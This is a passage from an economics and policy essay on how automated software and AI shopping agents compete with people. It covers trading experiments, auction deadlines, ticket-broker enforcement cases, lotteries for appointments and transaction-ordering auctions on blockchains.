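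Slowing the agents could also make people worse off. Human buyers got 65% of the surplus when they faced a fast monopolist and 11% when they faced a slow one. In the balanced markets, slowing the agents raised people's total share only from 49% to 51%. Whether a speed limit helps people therefore depends on how the software uses its speed and how much competition it faces.

### Letting people choose a strategy and software carry it out

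Unlike the experiments described so far, *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) changed the rule that gives speed its value. It compared continuous trading with batch auctions held every three seconds. The study ran 12 sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each with two groups of six people. Each group traded under one of the two designs for eight periods of about four minutes.

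At any moment, each participant could choose to quote prices, snipe other people's stale quotes or stay out, and an algorithm carried out the choice within a fraction of a second. Those who quoted also chose their spread. The ordinary connection took 0.5 seconds to reach the exchange, and anyone could pay to cut this to 0.1 seconds. The researchers picked one period at random to determine everyone's pay. In the cheapest version, using the faster connection for all of that period cost about $1.20.

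The experiment follows the model of Budish and his co-authors, which predicts that continuous trading will produce one quoter and five snipers, with all six paying for speed. Under batch auctions, a lead of 0.4 seconds matters for only about 13% of changes in the asset's value, so the model predicts that everyone will quote, no one will pay for speed and competition will reduce the spread to zero.

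Participants' behavior shifted in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted. With batch auctions, more of them quoted prices, fewer sniped and fewer bought the faster connection. Spreads were narrower and varied less. These differences appeared in all three versions of the experiment, which differed in how often the value changed, how often investors arrived and how much the faster connection cost.

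Two mistakes weakened the comparison. When several orders in the same batch had the same price, the batch exchange filled the earliest first, although the design was supposed to ignore arrival order. The batch screen also showed people more about what the others in their group were doing. Aldrich and López Vargas judge that neither mistake made much difference. The first would have preserved some reward for speed, so it is unlikely to explain why fewer people bought speed.

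This is good evidence that batching weakens the incentive to pay for speed, and it isolates that effect more cleanly than the Taiwan study could. It also shows that people with no experience of high-frequency trading can manage a fast algorithm when someone else has built it. But everyone in a group had the same algorithms and faced the same price for speed, while in a real market some people would have better software than others. The investors who benefited from the narrower spreads were also simulated, with orders generated by a computer.

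For people who trade by hand, the closest evidence comes from older experiments that compared continuous trading with batch auctions, without fast software. Aldrich and López Vargas summarize the results as mixed. A 1982 study found that continuous trading reached equilibrium faster and was more efficient, while a 1993 study found similar efficiency in both designs and narrower spreads in the batch auctions. Batching therefore doesn't seem to hurt human traders much when they trade only with each other. To learn whether it protects them from fast software, researchers would need to have people trade by hand against such software under each design.

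## eBay, Amazon and food-bank auctions: deadlines, proxy bids and sealed rounds

People have competed with simple bidding software in online auctions for more than 25 years. An eBay auction usually runs for several days, so speed hardly matters until the last minute, when a bid can arrive too late for anyone to answer it. Bidders call this late bidding sniping. Most of the evidence comes from people sniping each other by hand. It covers delays of a few seconds and the difference between bidders who are at their screens when an auction ends and those who are asleep or at work.

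### Stating a maximum in advance

eBay lets bidders delegate to a simple program, as Amazon did when it ran auctions. This is called proxy bidding. A bidder enters a maximum, which the site keeps secret, and the site bids just enough to keep that person in the lead. The bidder with the highest maximum wins and pays one small increment more than the second-highest maximum.

Suppose Maria, Ben and Chloe want the same camera and would pay at most $100, $70 and $85. The bid increment is $1. Maria enters $100 on Monday and goes away for the week. When Ben enters $70, the price rises to $71 and Maria stays in the lead. When Chloe enters $85, it rises to $86. Maria wins at $86 without being there, whether Chloe bids on Wednesday or one second before the end. If Chloe had been willing to pay $120, she would have won at $101, which is more than Maria was willing to pay.

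Now suppose Maria enters only $75 and plans to raise her bid if someone passes her.

| Maria's first bid | When Chloe bids $85 | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Any time | Fixed or extended | Maria wins at $86 |
| $75 | Wednesday | Fixed or extended | Maria raises her maximum to $100 and wins at $86 |
| $75 | Last second | Fixed | Chloe wins at $76 |
| $75 | Last second | Extended after a late bid | Maria wins at $86 if she is watching; otherwise Chloe wins at $76 |

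With a fixed deadline, Chloe gets the camera for $76 even though Maria would have paid $100. Chloe knew all along what the camera was worth to her. She gained by waiting because Maria had not yet entered her real limit.

eBay advised its users to enter their maximum early, but there are understandable reasons not to. Some beginners confuse proxy bidding with an ordinary auction, in which the winner pays the full amount of the winning bid. Others may want one camera and see five for sale. If they leave a maximum on all five, they could end up buying several.

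### Why bidders wait

Sniping is profitable in the camera example because another bidder raises their bid little by little. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002), Roth and Ockenfels describe two more reasons to wait.

One reason to bid late is that late bids sometimes fail to arrive, which can benefit the bidders as a group. Ockenfels and Roth (2006) model this in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*. Suppose two people each value an item at $20, the minimum price is $1, and a last-second bid has an 80% chance of getting through. If both bid early, they push the price to $20 and neither gains anything. If both wait, each has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of being the only one whose bid arrives. That bidder pays $1 and gains $19, so each gains an average of $3.04 by waiting. The seller receives about $13 on average instead of $20.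 The bidders don't need to agree to wait, because each knows that an early bid would start a bidding war.

Bidders also bid late to hide information. An antiques dealer who bids early reveals that a piece is probably genuine. One bidder told Roth and Ockenfels that a known expert who does this has "authenticated the item for free". Proxy bidding doesn't protect slower bidders when the dealer bids late. Someone who would have offered more after seeing the dealer's bid has no time to do so, and the site can bid only up to the maximum that person entered earlier.

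### Fixed and extended deadlines

An eBay auction ended at its scheduled time. On Amazon, a bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another bid. The two sites' rules were otherwise similar, so Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions from each, half for computers and half for antiques, completed between October 1999 and January 2000. They measured the timing of Amazon bids against the deadline that would have applied without the late bidding.

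| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions whose last bid came in the final hour | 163 | 54 |
| In the final ten minutes | 132 | 28 |
| In the final minute | 89 | 1 |
| In the final ten seconds | 29 | 0 |
| Auctions won by a bid in the final minute | 66 | 0 |

On eBay, late bidding was more common for antiques, where expert knowledge matters more. Experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon. Even if the two sites attracted different people, that alone would not explain why experience had opposite effects.

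Sniping by hand was unreliable. Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay, and about a fifth replied. Most said they planned their late bids in advance, often to avoid a bidding war. But 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived after the auction closed, and about 90% had sometimes missed the end because something came up. For each problem, the median estimate of how often it spoiled a planned late bid was about one time in ten.

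Fewer than 10% of the respondents used sniping software. One service, eSnipe, placed bids automatically a few seconds before the deadline, and 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. Its customers could be asleep when an auction ended and still be more likely to get a bid in than most people sniping by hand. eSnipe was auctioned on eBay that December, and the winning bid of $35,877.77 arrived 14 seconds before the close.

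### Testing the deadline in a laboratory

Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, removed the other differences between the two sites. They recruited 30 groups of six people and paired participants at random for a series of two-bidder auctions. The item was worth a different amount to each bidder, between $6 and $10, and the winner received their value minus the price.

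In three versions of the auction, the first stage let both bidders keep answering each other until neither wanted to bid again. They then had one chance to make a late bid. The auction ended there under the fixed deadline, but under the extended deadline, a late bid that arrived reopened the first stage. The researchers ran two fixed-deadline versions, one with a 20% chance that a late bid would fail and one with no failures. In a fourth version, each person made a single sealed bid.

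| | Extended deadline | Fixed, 20% of late bids fail | Fixed, no failures | Sealed bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People bidding late by the 18th auction | About 10% | 50% | 80% | – |
| First-stage price as a share of the final price, once bidders had experience | Over 90% | About 70% | Under 50% | – |
| Median revenue as a share of the loser's value | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

At the start, about 40% of people bid late in each of the three longer formats, so the differences between formats developed with practice. Late bidding was most common when late bids never failed. This is evidence against tacit cooperation as the main cause, because cooperating by bidding late keeps prices down only if some late bids get lost. It fits the simpler explanation that people were sniping opponents who raised their bids gradually.

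Auctions with an extended deadline brought in slightly more money than those with a fixed one, and the person who valued the item most won slightly more often. Bids that fail to arrive seem to matter more than bids that arrive late. Among experienced bidders facing a fixed deadline, the person with the higher value won 98% of the time when every late bid arrived, but only 88% when a fifth of them failed. Median revenue was $6.73 and $6.62, respectively. Ariely and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to the internet, where auctions often have more bidders and late bids may fail less often.

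Sealed bidding did worst on both measures, mainly because beginners bid too low and couldn't discover their mistake until the auction was over. In the other formats, they found out as soon as someone outbid them and could bid again.

Neither study tested people against modern software. Extending the deadline would give a person time to answer a program that bids in the last second, but the program can continue through any number of extensions, while a person eventually has to sleep. People who know the most they are willing to bid can avoid both problems by entering that amount as their maximum.

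### Sealed rounds at Feeding America

Feeding America, a nonprofit that distributes donated food across the United States, used sealed bids so that food banks did not have to watch an auction. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the regional food bank at the front of a queue. That food bank had four to six hours to accept, and the offer was often a poor match. For example, Feeding America offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

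Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes the replacement, which he helped design. About 210 food banks bid for truckloads using an invented currency called shares. Food banks in poorer areas receive more shares, and every night Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day.

The designers worried that in a continuous auction, a large food bank could assign an employee to watch the bidding and bid at the last moment, known as sniping, while a food bank with only a handful of staff could not. They therefore chose two sealed rounds each weekday, closing at noon and 4 p.m. Central time, with all the food listed at least two hours before each deadline. Bidders can't see each other's bids, so waiting until just before the deadline gives them no advantage.

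Unlike traders in Taiwan's batch auctions, who all paid the same price, each winner here pays its own bid. Prendergast had argued for charging the second-highest bid, as eBay roughly does, but others on the design committee thought it clearer for winners to pay what they bid. The drawback is that bidders have to guess how little they can offer and still win. Feeding America makes this easier by adjusting the supply of shares in line with the supply of food, so that past prices remain a useful guide. Although speed would give a program no advantage, one that studied those prices might still guess better than a busy manager.

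Small food banks could also borrow shares to afford expensive loads, join with others to split a truckload, or ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them. Everyone had three months to practise before the system started.

The evidence on participation is encouraging but indirect. Only food banks with below-median need, which tend to be the smaller ones, can borrow. Purchases using credit rose from 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months to about 11% between 2008 and 2011, which was nearly a quarter of the wins by food banks eligible to borrow. No food bank handed its bidding to Feeding America, except when a director was on vacation, and none appealed to the committee for fairness complaints. Prendergast concludes that small food banks were not at a disadvantage. They kept bidding and winning, but his article doesn't give the number that took part before and after the change. Under the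 old queue, all of them received offers automatically, so there was little room for participation to rise.

Small food banks also received more food relative to their need. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) finds that a food bank with 10% greater need used to receive 10% more food by weight, but received only 4.3% more under the auctions. Larger food banks usually have more donations, so they tend to save their shares or spend them on smaller quantities of better food, which leaves more of the cheaper food for the others. This gain came from letting food banks choose. We can't tell how much the sealed rounds added, because Feeding America never tried a continuous auction.

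The rounds were still running in late 2025. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows Daryle Bascom, who bids for a Missouri food bank most mornings. Bascom won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost one of baby formula, which went for 40,000. The winner, a New York food bank, had spent more shares on formula that day than Bascom had in total. Food banks with fewer shares could still be outbid, even though sealed bids made up for having few staff.

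### Platform rules on purchasing agents

eBay later moved from auctions towards fixed prices, as Chen and colleagues note. That gets rid of sniping, but when a seller has only one item, the first buyer to click gets it, so arrival order matters again. AI agents that shop for people could be good at finding such listings, and eBay has tightened its rules against them.

eBay's user agreement already prohibited "automated means" of using the site without permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new wording. The version in force since 20 February 2026 adds "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Taken literally, both versions also cover sniping software, though in 1999 eBay told users it would not accept complaints about sniping.

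EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that ChatGPT is exempt from eBay's restrictions, because eBay has worked with OpenAI to test a shopping agent. If so, a person could still compete against an approved agent but be unable to use a different one.

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but a federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore decided that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken the federal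 anti-hacking law.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling is narrow. An agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently, and websites can still enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that won an appeals court ruling on the same anti-hacking law after collecting public data from LinkedIn. LinkedIn then pursued it for breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. eBay could therefore still enforce its prohibition even if Amazon's original argument fails.

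### Whom the bans protect

For most purchases on Amazon, banning AI agents does little to protect human shoppers from faster rivals. If someone's agent buys a kettle, the next person can usually buy the same model. Amazon has more to lose from agents, because they can skip the advertisements and sponsored listings that a person would see. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion in 2025. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity accuses Amazon of trying to hold back competitors to its own AI tools. Amazon has its own purchasing agent, Buy for Me, introduced in April 2025.

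Amazon also has reasons that aren't about advertising. It told the court that it had to build new systems to detect Comet's automated traffic, and a site has a legitimate interest in knowing which visitors are programs. But Amazon could meet that need by requiring agents to identify themselves, without banning them. Perplexity had declined to make Comet's assistant identifiable. Identification would also have made the assistant easy to block.

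eBay has a stronger case for protecting people, because many of its listings are for a single item. An agent that checks for new listings every few seconds could buy the bargains before most people see them. According to Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, eBay wants to preserve the experience of human buyers and prevent uncontrolled bots from harming revenue. Both motives are plausible, but the rule is poorly matched to the first. It prohibits a slow agent that buys one lamp a year as well as a fast one that buys hundreds, and it lets eBay approve agents of either kind.

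Rules aimed at speed would be more precise. eBay could extend auctions after late bids, as Amazon did, or collect offers on a new fixed-price listing for an hour and choose a buyer at random. A limit on purchases per person would restrain heavy buyers whether or not they used software. These rules would also let people who can't watch a screen all day keep using an agent. An agent that understood what its owner wanted could bid on five cameras in turn and stop after winning one, which eBay's proxy system can't do.

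A ban also depends on detection, so it is least effective against agents built to look like people, a problem ticket sellers know well. If those hidden agents are also the fastest, human buyers may still face the same rivals without being allowed an agent of their own.

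## Concert tickets and public appointments: bots in first-come, first-served queues

Concert tickets and public appointments have a fixed price or none, so when they run short, they go to whoever books first. Someone with a fast program can claim them moments after they appear and sell them to slower people.

### How brokers get around ticket limits

Ticket sellers usually limit how many tickets each customer can buy. Professional resellers, known as brokers, get around the limit by posing as many customers. In October 2026 the US government sued one broker, REPS & Co. of San Diego. The complaint alleges that since 2022 the company has spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets and made at least $120.8 million in profit (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*). REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines, disguised its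 computers' internet addresses and wrote an "Error Bible" to help staff get past Ticketmaster's restrictions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, says Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, used similar methods. Ticketmaster sometimes texts buyers a code to verify their accounts. Key allegedly used SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards, to receive these codes for thousands of fake or purchased accounts. The FTC also says a third broker, Elite Events, generated thousands of virtual credit card numbers.

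| Broker | Concert | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPS & Co. | Beyoncé, Kansas City | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | 4–8 |
| Key Investment Group | Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Elite Events | Metallica, Virginia Tech | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 6 |

The average account stayed within or close to the limit. A per-account limit therefore does little to restrain a broker who can keep opening accounts.

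These cases are better evidence for the advantage of acting more often than of reacting sooner. WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) refers to "thousands of accounts, or bots", as if the two were the same, but Elite Events employed hundreds of people to buy tickets, and it bought the Metallica tickets over about six months. The official figures include the numbers of accounts and tickets, but not how quickly anyone bought the tickets.

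Most tickets probably earn brokers very little. REPS allegedly made about $109 on each Beyoncé ticket, but its profit averaged only about $6.50 across all the tickets it bought, if the government's minimum figure is close to the true one. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) estimates that brokers and ticket platforms together add over $11 billion a year to the price of American live events. That total includes the platforms' service charges, so the brokers' share is smaller.

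### The BOTS Act and its enforcement

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing the technology a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted ticket limits or its rules about the order of purchases. It also prohibits reselling tickets that someone knowingly obtained this way. Buying quickly is not itself an offence. Under this wording, a fan whose AI agent bought two tickets would break the law only if the agent bypassed a control, such as a test designed to keep programs out.

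The government brought no cases under the Act for more than four years after it passed. The Justice Department announced the first three settlements in January 2021, with brokers who had allegedly used bots to fool such tests. When the FTC sued Key in August 2025, the National Consumers League called it only the second time in nearly a decade that the agency had enforced the law.

| Date | Defendant | Position in late November 2026 |
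|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Three New York brokers | Penalties of $31.6 million, reduced to about $3.7 million if they met the terms |
| August 2025 | Key Investment Group | Case continuing |
| September 2025 | Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation | Case continuing |
| July 2026 | Elite Events | Penalty of $10.7 million, reduced to $300,000 because the defendants couldn't pay more |
| October 2026 | REPS & Co. | Case continuing |

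The four settlements require brokers to pay about $4 million in total. That seems a weak deterrent compared with the profits REPS allegedly made, although the settlements also ban the defendants from using the same methods again.

Key argues that Congress wrote the BOTS Act to stop malicious software. A company representative told PYMNTS that, under the FTC's interpretation, anyone who uses more than one account could be breaking federal law (*FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*). In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the argument that brokers who use thousands of accounts are immune if they don't use bots (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*). A constitutional challenge is still before the court (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*). If the ruling stands, brokers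 won't be able to avoid the Act by replacing programs with low-paid workers.

The Ticketmaster case could have a wider effect, because the company sells tickets for about 80% of major concert venues. Ticketmaster collects fees when it sells a ticket and again when a broker resells that ticket on its site. The FTC and seven states allege that it knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits. An internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. According to the complaint, an executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy", and in 2021 Ticketmaster decided against third-party identity verification because it was "too effective".

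Ticketmaster argued that it enforces its limits and isn't liable for what brokers do. A judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case in September 2026, but the company still says the suit "will ultimately fail" (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has asked for October 2028 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). If the allegations are true, Ticketmaster had a financial reason not to spot brokers, even though it was the company best placed to do so.

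### Selling free appointments

Public offices have the same problem even though their appointments are free. After the Syrian civil war began, visa appointments at German consulates in the Middle East disappeared almost as soon as they opened, yet many of the people booked never came. Scalpers, who book places only to resell them, were charging up to $500 for an appointment, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021).

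The German Foreign Office asked economists for help, and they proposed replacing the queue with a lottery (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021, *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems*). An earlier version of the paper (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) lists similar black markets for appointments with Irish immigration services, American driver's licence offices and Chinese hospitals, where scalpers charged up to 50 times the official price.

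Scalpers could get around the consulates' identity checks by booking places under false names, then cancelling and immediately rebooking them in customers' names. The Foreign Office tried delaying the release of cancelled places, but a program that checks the page constantly still gets them first. Keeping release times secret doesn't help either, and may even favour scalpers, since people can't watch the page all day.

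### Why scalping pays under one rule and not the other

Suppose an office has four appointments and five people want one. An appointment is worth between 50 and 100 points to each person, with every value in that range equally likely. Running a scalping business costs 150 points. Under first-come booking, it works like this:

1. The scalper's program books all four appointments under invented names.
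2. The five people find nothing left, so they can get an appointment only by buying one.
3. The scalper charges 60 points. Each person has an 80% chance of valuing an appointment at more than that.
4. For each buyer, the scalper cancels a false booking and rebooks it in the buyer's name.

An average of 5 × 0.8 = 4 people want to buy. The probability that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and in that case one of them goes without. The scalper therefore sells an average of 4 − 0.33 = 3.67 appointments and makes a profit of 3.67 × 60 − 150, or about 70 points. Scalping is profitable only when enough people want appointments. With only three people, the best the scalper can do is sell three appointments at 50 points each, which just covers the costs.

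Now suppose the office collects applications all day and draws four names in the evening. It accepts one application per identity and puts any cancelled appointment into the next day's draw.

1. The scalper submits 995 applications under invented names, and the five people apply for themselves.
2. Each of the 1,000 applications has a 0.4% chance of success, so the scalper will probably win all four appointments.
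3. The scalper can't use them. If the scalper cancels one, it goes into the next draw, where a customer has no better chance than anyone else.
4. The scalper could instead apply in a customer's real name. But that application would have the same 0.4% chance as the customer's own, which is free.

No one has a reason to pay, so the scalper loses the 150 points and should stay out of the market. Everyone then has an 80% chance of an appointment.

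The lottery and the identity rule both matter. If the office kept first-come booking but prevented transfers, people who expected to be too slow would give a scalper their names in advance and pay for the faster booking. If it held a lottery without checking identities, the scalper could enter many times and sell the winning places.

The remaining threat is that a scalper could flood the draw out of spite, or to frighten people into paying, and leave the consulate with four empty appointments. In theory, one person might then buy the scalper's service to stop the flood, but that single sale would have to cover all the scalper's costs.

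### The laboratory results

Hakimov and colleagues tested the two systems with 240 participants at the Technical University of Berlin. They formed 40 groups, each with one scalper and up to five people who wanted appointments, and played 40 rounds for money. The groups used first-come booking for ten rounds and the lottery for ten, then repeated the sequence. The table gives averages from the second half, when everyone had used both systems.

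| | First come, five people | First come, three people | Lottery, five people | Lottery, three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpers who entered the market | 79% | 47% | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| Scalper's profit per round, in points | +22.8 | −20.3 | −22.7 | −10 |
| Payoff to people wanting appointments, adjusted for scarcity | 37 | 55 | 69 | 74 |
| Usable appointments filled | about 90% | 80–85% | about 90% | about 95% |

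Most scalpers returned when first-come booking was restored and left again when the second lottery began, so growing experience alone can't explain the difference. Some still entered the lottery at a loss. When five people wanted appointments, 41% of the scalpers who entered submitted at least ten applications, which made it hard for anyone else to win. Under first-come booking, scalpers earned less than the theory predicts. People refused to buy in about a quarter of the cases where buying would have left them better off, perhaps to punish the scalper.

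One advantage of first-come booking was that appointments went more often to the people who valued them most, because they were more willing to pay scalpers. Outside the laboratory, though, willingness to pay also depends on income, and a refugee who can't afford $500 may need the visa as much as someone who can. This weakens the case an economist might make for scalping, or for the office charging a higher price itself.

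The experiment doesn't show how large a speed gap has to be before scalping is profitable, because the researchers let the scalper book first. It also didn't test the identity check, because the software gave each person exactly one application. But it is good evidence about how people respond once an institution has solved those problems.

A lottery also has drawbacks for honest applicants. They have to wait until evening for an answer, and some will lose many draws in a row. If 500 people apply for 100 appointments each day, about 11% of those who keep applying will still have nothing after ten draws. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving people extra entries for each day they have waited. A waiting list would also stop scalpers, but applicants wouldn't know their date in advance, and people might join before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rental apartment has reached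 20 years, parents put newborn babies on the list.

### One entry per person

Organisers of the football World Cup final and Wimbledon already sell some tickets by lottery. This removes the reward for speed, but it can increase the reward for having many accounts. If a broker submits k entries and everyone else submits N in total, the broker can expect to win k/(N + k) of the tickets. Against 50,000 fans who each enter once, a broker with 1,300 accounts can expect about 2.5% of the tickets, and a broker with 50,000 accounts can expect half.

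Suppose each winning entry can buy six tickets, the chance of winning is 10%, and the broker makes $109 per ticket, as REPS allegedly did with Beyoncé. An entry is then worth about $65 on average, so the broker profits from each added account that costs less than that. The researchers doubt their system would work for major concerts and sports events, because checking identities at the door would be too burdensome.

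Checking identity documents is the most direct way to enforce one entry per person. This suits a consulate, which has to see an applicant's passport anyway, but a stadium would have to check tens of thousands of people in a few hours. The ticket company could verify buyers online instead, but it would then hold copies of their documents, which thieves might steal. Either kind of check can exclude people without current papers, who may include teenagers and recent migrants.

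A ticket that only the named buyer can use is much harder to resell. A buyer who falls ill also can't give it to a friend, though the seller could offer refunds and put returned tickets into another draw. The seller could allow a named guest, but a broker might sell that place too. Limiting the resale price would be less intrusive, because regulators could enforce the limit on the main resale sites without asking every fan for a passport, though some sales would move elsewhere. Shearer argues that reselling above face value is an unfair practice under existing law, and that fans don't need a broker industry to resell tickets they can't use.

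Deposits make it expensive to flood a lottery with false applications, and they require no personal information beyond a means of payment. If a consulate asked for €5 with each application and returned it to everyone who lost the draw or attended their appointment, ten million false applications would tie up €50 million. Deposits deter scalpers much less under first-come booking, because a scalper can add the cost of unsold places to the price of the others. Concert brokers could also afford deposits more easily than many fans. A $100 deposit on 1,300 accounts comes to $130,000, a small sum for a company that spent over a billion dollars on tickets.

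*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An organisation such as a government checks each person once and issues one digital credential, which the person keeps on a phone. In a ticket lottery, the phone could combine a secret number in the credential with the name of the event to produce a code. It would also prove mathematically that the code came from a valid credential, without revealing which one. A second entry from the same credential would produce the same code, so the site could reject it. The code would be different for each event, so nobody could use the codes to follow a fan from one event to another.

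This protects privacy better than collecting passports, but people still have to trust the issuer and be able to reach it. When someone loses the phone that holds their credential, the issuer has to replace the credential and cancel the old one so that it can't be used for a second entry. If a site accepts credentials from several issuers, one person might get one from each.

Brokers could also pay people to lend their credentials. In the example above, a broker could offer $20 for an entry worth $65. Elite Events already had hundreds of people working for it, and each could have obtained a genuine credential. Credentials would limit a broker to one entry per recruit, but to prevent resale, the seller would still need to tie each ticket to the person who entered.

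A credential can also work for people who delegate, because it shows that a person is behind the application without requiring that person to fill in the form. A fan who works nights could have an AI agent enter the draw and would get one chance, like everyone else.

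## Blockchain exchanges and prediction markets: selling, batching and delaying priority

Unlike ticket sellers, which try to keep programs out, blockchain exchanges let anyone trade with any software, so their developers have concentrated on the rules for who goes first. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Most blockchains are public, so researchers don't need a regulator's help to see failed attempts to trade first.

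### How a bot overtakes a pending trade

Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, adds transactions in bundles called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. A user sends a signed transaction to the network, where anyone can read it while it waits to be included in a block. Whoever builds the block chooses the order of its transactions.

On many Ethereum exchanges, people trade with a pool of two currencies that others have deposited, rather than through an order book. A formula sets the price. One common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and $200,000 in digital dollars, so the product is 20 million. Alice sends $10,000 to buy ether. If her trade comes next, the pool will hold $210,000 and 20,000,000 / 210,000 = 95.24 ether, so she gets 4.76 ether. The price may move while she waits, so she agrees to accept as little as 4.52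 ether, which is 5% less.

A bot reads a person's order and pays to have one trade placed just before it and another just after, which traders call a sandwich attack.

| Order in the block | Pays | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bot buys | $5,000 | 2.44 ether |
| 2. Alice buys | $10,000 | 4.54 ether |
| 3. Bot sells | 2.44 ether | $5,493 |

Alice gets 0.22 ether less than she otherwise would have, and the bot makes $493 before fees. If she set a stricter minimum, she would lose less to bots, but her trade would fail more often when the price moved for ordinary reasons.

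Maximal extractable value is the usual name for the money someone can make by choosing, buying or winning a place in the order of transactions. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) credits *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2020) with the first formal account of it. Daian and colleagues found bots outbidding one another on fees to get ahead in the order.

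Ethereum already processes trades in batches, but this doesn't protect Alice. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that the block builder controls each batch. Trades inside it still happen one after another at different prices, so a place near the front is worth paying for.

### Selling a head start on Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply away from Ethereum and posts the results there in bulk. A single operator, the sequencer, handles transactions in the order they arrive. Traders on Arbitrum most often race to exploit out-of-date prices. When ether rises on Binance, its price in an Arbitrum pool stays the same until someone trades there, so the first buyer profits at the expense of the pool's depositors. Network delays are partly random, so bots used to send many copies of the same transaction to improve the chance that one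 arrived first, and paid a fee for each copy that failed.

Since 17 April 2025, Arbitrum has auctioned a head start for transactions through a system called Timeboost. The highest sealed bid wins each minute, and the winner pays the amount of the second-highest bid. During that minute, the winner's transactions are not delayed, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds.

Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, compared Arbitrum with four other networks over the two months before and after the change. Duplicate transactions on Arbitrum fell relative to the other networks. Their estimates for Arbitrum alone imply a drop of 36–44% after adjusting for trading volume and fees. Traders without the head start failed more often in contested trades.

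Messias and Ferreira Torres, whose data run to April 2026, are more critical. About 30% of transactions in the fast lane failed. Across the whole network, the failure rate fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop Timeboost caused. Three companies won 99.74% of the auctions: the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, which resells access to the fast lane.

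By then the auctions had brought in about $7.1 million for the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation through which holders of Arbitrum's token govern the network. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wintermute and Selini paid $579,000 in August 2025. Their estimated trading profits before this cost were $1.07 million, or $2.14 million counting only the profitable trades. Arbitrum therefore collected between 27% and 54% of the firms' estimated profits from the fast lane.

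In February 2026, both firms largely stopped bidding against each other and began using the fast lane through Kairos. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) tracked the price after this change.

| Period in 2026 | Minimum bid | Main winners | Price paid as a share of the top bid | Payments as a share of the two firms' profits |
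|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 ether | Selini 53%, Wintermute 45% | 62.7% | 7.4% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 ether | Kairos 99.6% | 42.5% | 5.8% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 ether | Hardly any bids | – | 0.4% |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 ether | Kairos 78% | 14.8% | 6.0% |

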